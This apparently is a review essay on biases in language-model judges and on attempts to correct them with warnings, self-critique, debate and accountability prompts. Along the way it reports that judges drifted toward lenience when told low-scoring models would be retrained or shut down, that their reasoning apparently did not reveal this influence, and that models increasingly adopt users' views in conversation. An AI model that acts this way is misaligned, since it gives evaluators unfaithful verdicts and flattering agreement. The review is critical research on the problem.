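Writing reasons can make a judge more accurate even when the reasons omit something that influenced its verdicts, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a judge without reasons is right on 70 of 100 pairs, and that a label caused 15 of its 30 errors. When it writes reasons first, it detects several factual mistakes that it had missed, and it is right on 82. The label still causes 10 of the remaining 18 errors but does not appear in the reasons. Those 10 explanations are misleading, but the judge would make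 12 more errors if it did not write reasons.

Reasoning can make a judge more accurate without showing what moved its verdict, and Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge may be an example. Thinking made it more accurate on hard chat pairs, but padding still swayed it there, and the experiment did not test whether its reasoning ever mentioned the padding. By contrast, the fiction judges trained on LitBench agreed less with readers when they wrote reasons, which would count as harm even if every reason accurately described what moved them.

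Naming a cue does not protect a judge from it either. In one of Wang and colleagues' transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that 90% of people preferred the other answer, and in another it wrote that a professor had endorsed a doubtful option. It followed the cue both times. In a third transcript, the judge had to compare two answers about where a pear was at the beginning of a story, and the prompt added that answer A "will go hiking this weekend". The judge wrote that the remark seemed unrelated and might be a typing error, but it spent its reasoning trying to make sense of the prompt and then chose the wrong answer.

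## Telling model judges to reflect, argue the other side or answer to an audience

The experiments on people suggest several remedies for a judge that notices a cue and follows it anyway, such as a warning, an instruction to consider the opposite, or the expectation of having to justify the verdict. Each is easy to test on a model judge by adding an instruction to the prompt. Researchers have tested warnings and requests to reflect on models several times, but they have hardly tested arguing for the other side and have tested accountability only indirectly.

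### Warnings and self-reflection

After measuring how far cues misled five judges, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by giving the same judges extra instructions. One set warned the judge and gave advice on each kind of cue, such as "Don't let popular opinions sway your judgment". Another asked the judge to reflect on its reasoning and correct any bias it found, without naming a bias. A third included five worked examples for each cue in the prompt, with an analysis of why the judge should disregard the cue.

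The researchers report that the warning reduced bias by "up to" 19% and reflection by "up to" 16%. Both figures are percentage-point gains in accuracy, averaged over the five judges, for the most favourable combination of cue and question set. The table gives the judges' average accuracy in four combinations.

| Cue and question set | No cue | Cue | Cue and warning | Cue and reflection | Cue and examples |
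|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, Truthy pairs | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| False majority, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| False authority, Truthy pairs | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| False authority, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |

The warning and the request to reflect helped most where a cue had lowered accuracy a lot. The false majority lowered the judges' average accuracy on the Truthy pairs by 17 points, and the warning raised it by 19. The false authority lowered it in chemistry by 16 points, and reflection restored all 16. In the other two rows the cue had hardly changed average accuracy, so there was little to regain. Neither instruction did much about the effect of answer order. When the right answer came first or last, the warning changed average accuracy by between −2 and +2 points, and reflection by between −1 and +4. Across all eight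 averages for majorities, authorities and order, the median gain was 1.5 points for the warning and 3 for reflection.

The remedies also helped some judges little or not at all, which the averages don't show. The false authority cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in chemistry from 51% to 20%, and the warning raised it only to 24% and reflection to 34%. Reflection did not improve the same model's accuracy against the false majority on the Truthy pairs. The warning lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy on chemistry questions with a false majority from 43% to 31%. Wang and colleagues conclude that reflection suits reasoning models best, but this is clear in only one of the four combinations in the table. In the other three, the average gains of the reasoning and non-reasoning models differed by at most a point.

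Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since GPT-4o's accuracy on the chemistry questions without any cue was 53% in two of the experiments and 30% in another.

Another problem is that some remedies raised accuracy by more than the false claims had lowered it. The false authority lowered R1-70b's accuracy in chemistry by only 2 points, but reflection raised it by 22. With worked examples, the judges were right on 74% of the Truthy pairs with a false majority, compared with 64% when nobody mentioned a majority. The claims always favoured a wrong answer, and the majority and the professor are also wrong in the examples that the researchers print. A judge that learned to choose against the claim would therefore score better than one that ignored it. In ordinary use, this habit would be a new bias, because majorities are often right. Wang and colleagues did not test the remedies with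 true claims.

They also chose the Truthy pairs as the preference set most prone to bias, but the majority claim had done less harm there than on any of the other three sets. It had lowered the judges' performance on the Emerton pairs by an average of 38 points, and the experiment does not show how well a warning works against an effect that large.

### A second look at the verdict

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three newer judges on seven cues, with 500 questions for each. Their plain prompt already told the judge to avoid bias and be "as objective as possible", so it corresponds to the request for fairness in Lord, Lepper and Preston's experiments. The warning version also described the one cue that was present. In the self-critique version, the judge gave its verdict under the plain prompt, reasoned step by step about whether that verdict showed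 the bias in question, and then judged again given this analysis.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with the plain prompt, the warning and the self-critique, in that order. The figures for answer order are for consistency instead.

| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Order | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
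| Majority claim | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Positive tone | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Fake citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Confident tone | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Polished formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

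The warning improved 13 of the 21 results and worsened 7, with a median gain of 1.4 points, so the researchers exaggerate when they call its improvements consistent. The self-critique improved 20 of the 21, with a median gain of 3.8 points. Small differences may be due to chance, since Claude's consistency under the same self-critique procedure was 91.8% in one set of results and 92.6% in another. Other judges may be less steady. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of a judge's results on individual prompts changed when the researchers reran the same test, though the two models being compared were chosen to be closely matched. If that share of 500 verdicts flipped at random in both directions, accuracy would typically move by about 2 points.

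The warning did not help against padding or polished formatting. Both cues came with mathematics questions, where a judge warned that a long solution may be wrong still has to find the mistake. With the self-critique, Gemma's accuracy on padded answers rose from 76% to 92%, perhaps because the critique gave it another chance to solve the problem. Yin and colleagues did not test a second look that left out bias, so the gain may come from extra reasoning rather than from thinking about bias. Jayarao and colleagues raised their 4B judge's average consistency under padding from 74% to 83% just by switching thinking on.

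The warning worked better than the self-critique against fake citations. Of the 106 questions Claude got wrong with the plain prompt, the warning corrected 62 and the self-critique 28. One question was what link Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The correct answer was a hesitant statement that vaccines and autism are not linked, and the wrong one cited the paper as documenting a link. In its critique, the judge wrote that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing. But it kept its verdict, writing that the wrong answer responded to the question more directly and that its choice had rested on relevance, not authority.

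The model judge behaved like the court judges who found lawful grounds for a biased result. The critique prompt made this easier by requiring "clear, specific evidence" of bias and treating doubtful cases as unbiased. A judge can nearly always name some legitimate quality that might have produced its verdict. The warning avoids this problem because it comes before the judge has a verdict to defend. Liu's Chinese judges and Tetlock's participants were also less defensive when they had not yet taken a position.

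Yin and colleagues also had Claude look for "any systematic bias" without naming one. For order and positive tone, this general critique worked as well as one that named the bias. For padding, it corrected 4 of 30 errors, while the critique that named padding corrected 23. People using a model judge often don't know which cues are present. Listing all seven biases in the critique prompt was a reasonable substitute, correcting 19 of the 30 padding errors.

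People who read a warning about anchoring still moved towards the anchor. A model judge may find it easier to resist a cue that is a separate sentence, such as a claim about what 90% of people prefer, because it can identify and ignore that sentence. A person who has been thinking about Mercedes and BMWs cannot easily tell which thoughts the anchor brought to mind.

The test has the same weakness as Wang and colleagues'. For citations, confident tone and formatting, the researchers always added the attractive feature to the wrong answer and made the right one plainer or more hesitant. A judge that penalised every citation would have picked the right answer every time, so accuracy on these pairs can't distinguish it from a judge that ignores citations. This matters in practice because Lukassen and colleagues found that recent models already penalise padding.

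### Remedies that do not travel between models

*Judging the Judges* compared nine remedies on five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in runs from April to June 2025. None of them warns the judge or asks it to reflect, but the comparison is relevant to whether a remedy that works on one company's model will work on another's. The table gives the change that three of the remedies made in agreement with human verdicts, in percentage points. On MT-Bench, people called about a quarter of the 400 sampled pairs a tie, while every pair in LLMBar has one clearly better answer. In the combined remedy, the judge reasons and fills in a rubric for both orders of the answers.

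| Remedy and test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step, MT-Bench | +0.2 | +2.0 | +7.2 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Judging both orders, MT-Bench | +0.7 | +4.7 | +0.8 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Combined, MT-Bench | −0.5 | +7.5 | +11.5 | +0.7 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning step by step, LLMBar | 0.0 | +3.0 | +13.0 | +3.0 | +4.0 |
| Judging both orders, LLMBar | −7.5 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −11.1 | −6.5 |
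| Combined, LLMBar | −7.0 | +1.0 | +4.0 | −8.1 | −13.0 |

The combined remedy worked best on MT-Bench for Claude, Flash and Llama, but did almost nothing for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o. Its effect therefore differed even between Gemini Pro and Flash, which come from the same company. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama's score by 13 points. Claude gained the most from step-by-step reasoning on both tests, but it also had the most room to improve on MT-Bench, where its 58% was the lowest score before any remedy.

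The losses on LLMBar come largely from recording a tie whenever a judge's verdicts on the two orders conflict. One answer in LLMBar is always better, so every recorded tie is an error, even if one of the two verdicts was right. On MT-Bench the ties often match people's judgments, because people also called many pairs a tie. Judging both orders is meant to cancel the effect of order, but order hardly affected these judges when the two answers were identical. Much of the gain on MT-Bench probably comes from the extra ties, so a user who read only those results would probably overestimate how much judging both orders improves a judge's accuracy.

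The largest bias in these judges was a preference for formatted text. The researcher gave them the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type, and subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for markdown. The difference was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.68 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, two human readers chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the difference to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and 0.49 for Claude, so both still strongly preferred markdown.

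Reasoning step by step also shifted most judges toward longer answers. On pairs that differed only in padding, GPT-4o went from almost neutral (−0.04) to clearly preferring the longer answer (+0.26), and Claude went from slightly preferring the shorter answer (−0.12) to slightly preferring the longer one (+0.06). Each figure comes from only 50 pairs, but the preference for length rose in four of the five judges and fell in none. Reducing one bias can therefore strengthen another, and a test of only the first would miss this.

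### Arguing for the other answer

No published experiment seems to have compared a plain request for fairness with telling a model judge to argue for the answer it rejected, or to list points for both answers. The nearest instruction is Yin and colleagues' warning about order, which tells a judge that leans towards the first answer "by default" to "reconsider whether Output (b) might actually be better". Compared with the plain prompt, which asks for objectivity, consistency fell by 1.8 points for Claude and rose by 3.9 for gpt-oss and 2.7 for Gemma.

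Unlike considering the opposite, that instruction leads a judge to reconsider only if it first detects possible bias in itself. Lord and colleagues' participants had to imagine the opposite result whether or not they felt biased. The self-critique has the same weakness, because the judge checks whether its verdict was biased, not whether the other answer is right. On the question about Wakefield's paper, a judge required to write the best case for the hesitant answer would have had to write that vaccines and autism are not linked, though it might still have kept its verdict.

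An outside critic can also make a judge less reliable. Yin and colleagues tested a small model that other researchers had trained to detect bias in verdicts, including bias from the order of the answers. When the prompt included its criticism, Gemma's consistency when the answers were swapped fell from 83.7% to 60.4%, and the other two judges also became less consistent. Similarly, arguments shifted the estimates of Mussweiler and colleagues' students, whether the arguments were right or wrong.

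Other researchers divide the two sides between models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a 2024 paper, each debater defends an assigned answer to a question about a story. The debaters' instructions include listing the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument and choosing quotations from the story to disprove it. The debate gives the judge arguments it might not have thought of, which addresses the failure that Lord and colleagues identified in people. But the judge may treat arguments it reads differently from arguments it had to find itself.

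Cognitive biases can also affect the judge of a debate, as the title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) asserts. The study had people and six language models judge debates about who had committed a crime, with one side arguing for the true answer and the other for a false one.

In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a judge and a critic comment on each other's opinions for several rounds before the judge gives final scores. In one printed debate, the judge's scores change from round to round, and its verdict differs from the one reached in a debate on the same answers without the cue. The paper suggests that the order of the answers may have influenced both participants. In another debate, neither participant prefers a padded answer. Single transcripts cannot show which outcome is usual, but *Judging the Judges* cites the paper as evidence that adding perspectives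 can amplify some biases. Two participants that share a bias may confirm each other's first impression, while a single judge arguing against itself would be less free to confirm its own.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that structured debate can change judges' decisions substantially, but that nobody can attribute the shifts to deliberation without a record of how the software read the replies. For example, the software might look for a verdict on the last line and record the first answer as the winner when it finds none. If long debates more often end without a verdict there, the first answer will win more often, whatever the participants argued.

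### Telling a judge that its verdict matters

Published studies do not seem to have tested accountability in model judges, for instance by telling a judge that an expert will read its verdict and ask how it got there. Two experiments come close, one on models that learn they are being scored and one on judges that learn the consequences of their verdicts.

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model has to decide how far to trust reporters who make claims about a chip it cannot see. The paper compared rules under which nobody scored the model's estimates of a reporter's reliability with rules under which the model was told it would be judged on accuracy. When the model had no evidence of whether past reports were true, telling it this made its results worse in most cases. A model that was told nothing about scoring presumed that reporters were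 honest and scored 0.81. In another version, the model saw after each round whether the report had been true, so it had a record to rely on.

This result fits the finding that accountability makes people use the information they have but doesn't give them information they lack. The task is very different from judging answers, though. A judge comparing two essays has all the evidence in its prompt, and telling it to expect a check might make it read more closely.

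The second experiment, *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), did use judges. Three models labeled 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. They saw every answer four times, once with a neutral prompt and three times with a remark about the consequences for the model that wrote it: models with consistently low scores would be retrained, models with consistently low scores would be shut down permanently, or models with high scores would be used by millions of people. The researchers expected the judges to become lenient in the first two cases and strict in the third.

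The judges became slightly more lenient in all three. The largest shift was on subtly harmful answers to harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, called 33.1% of these unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide use. On a second set of requests, the same remark made the same judge 2.4 points stricter.

Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of about 3 points, but their detailed results for the two safety sets give an average of 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of judge, remark and type of answer, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 stayed the same. That split would be unlikely to arise by chance if the combinations were independent, but they are not, because each judge's results with all three remarks share the same neutral baseline. The researchers also did not test a harmless extra sentence, so any added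 remark about the evaluation might have had a similar effect.

Leniency can also reduce some errors. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called 10% of the harmless answers in one set unsafe with the neutral prompt, but 7.3% with each remark. A judge that becomes more lenient makes fewer mistakes of one kind and more of another, as do the analysts who warn on weaker evidence after a public outcry.

The researchers searched DeepSeek-R1-32B's reasoning for words connected with the consequences and found none in 4,560 verdicts. They conclude that the influence was invisible in the reasoning. But their list included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear somewhere in thousands of discussions of harmful chemicals and drugs, so the search may not have processed the reasoning properly.

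In their experiment, the consequences fall on the model being judged, whereas an accountable judge has something at stake itself, or at least someone to satisfy. If the leniency is real, it looks more like sympathy or reluctance to cause trouble than like preparing to answer questions.

### Leaning towards an opinion the model knows

Conversations provide the clearest evidence that models lean towards a known opinion. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that a model more often endorses an answer that conflicts with its own when a user proposes it in a follow-up message than when the model compares the two answers side by side. The content is the same in both cases, but in the conversation somebody holds the opinion and is waiting for a reply, much like the partner in Tetlock's experiment.

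The model has also already given its own answer in the conversation. Tetlock's participants held more firmly to positions they had already taken, but models apparently change theirs. One reason may be that a person who changes position in front of someone looks inconsistent, while developers train models on human ratings, which may favor agreement.

The effect may also grow over a conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 13 models through 300 conversations with simulated users who held a definite view. The share of conversations in which the model's position matched the user's rose from 22% at the start to 71% at the end with direct probing, and from 41% to 78% with indirect probing. These figures don't isolate the effect of knowing the user's opinion, because some of the models would have held the same position anyway, and a user who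 argues over several turns supplies reasons as well as pressure.

In judging tasks, the nearest equivalent is telling the judge that most people prefer one answer. The judge learns an opinion but does not have to answer to the people who hold it. Ye and colleagues varied the size of the claimed majority and found that it did not significantly change how many verdicts stayed the same. If judges treated the majority as evidence, a claimed majority of 90% should have influenced them more than one of 60%. The result fits better with judges reacting to the presence of a favoured answer, though it does not show whether an expected reader's opinion would have the same effect.

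A fair test would keep the judge's task the same and change only whom the verdict is for. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a similar design. The researchers first ask a model for its own assessment of something a person did or believes, taken from a Reddit post. They then give the model the same post as a message from its author and compare the position in the reply with the first assessment. A gap means that the model gives the author a different judgment than it gives when asked separately.
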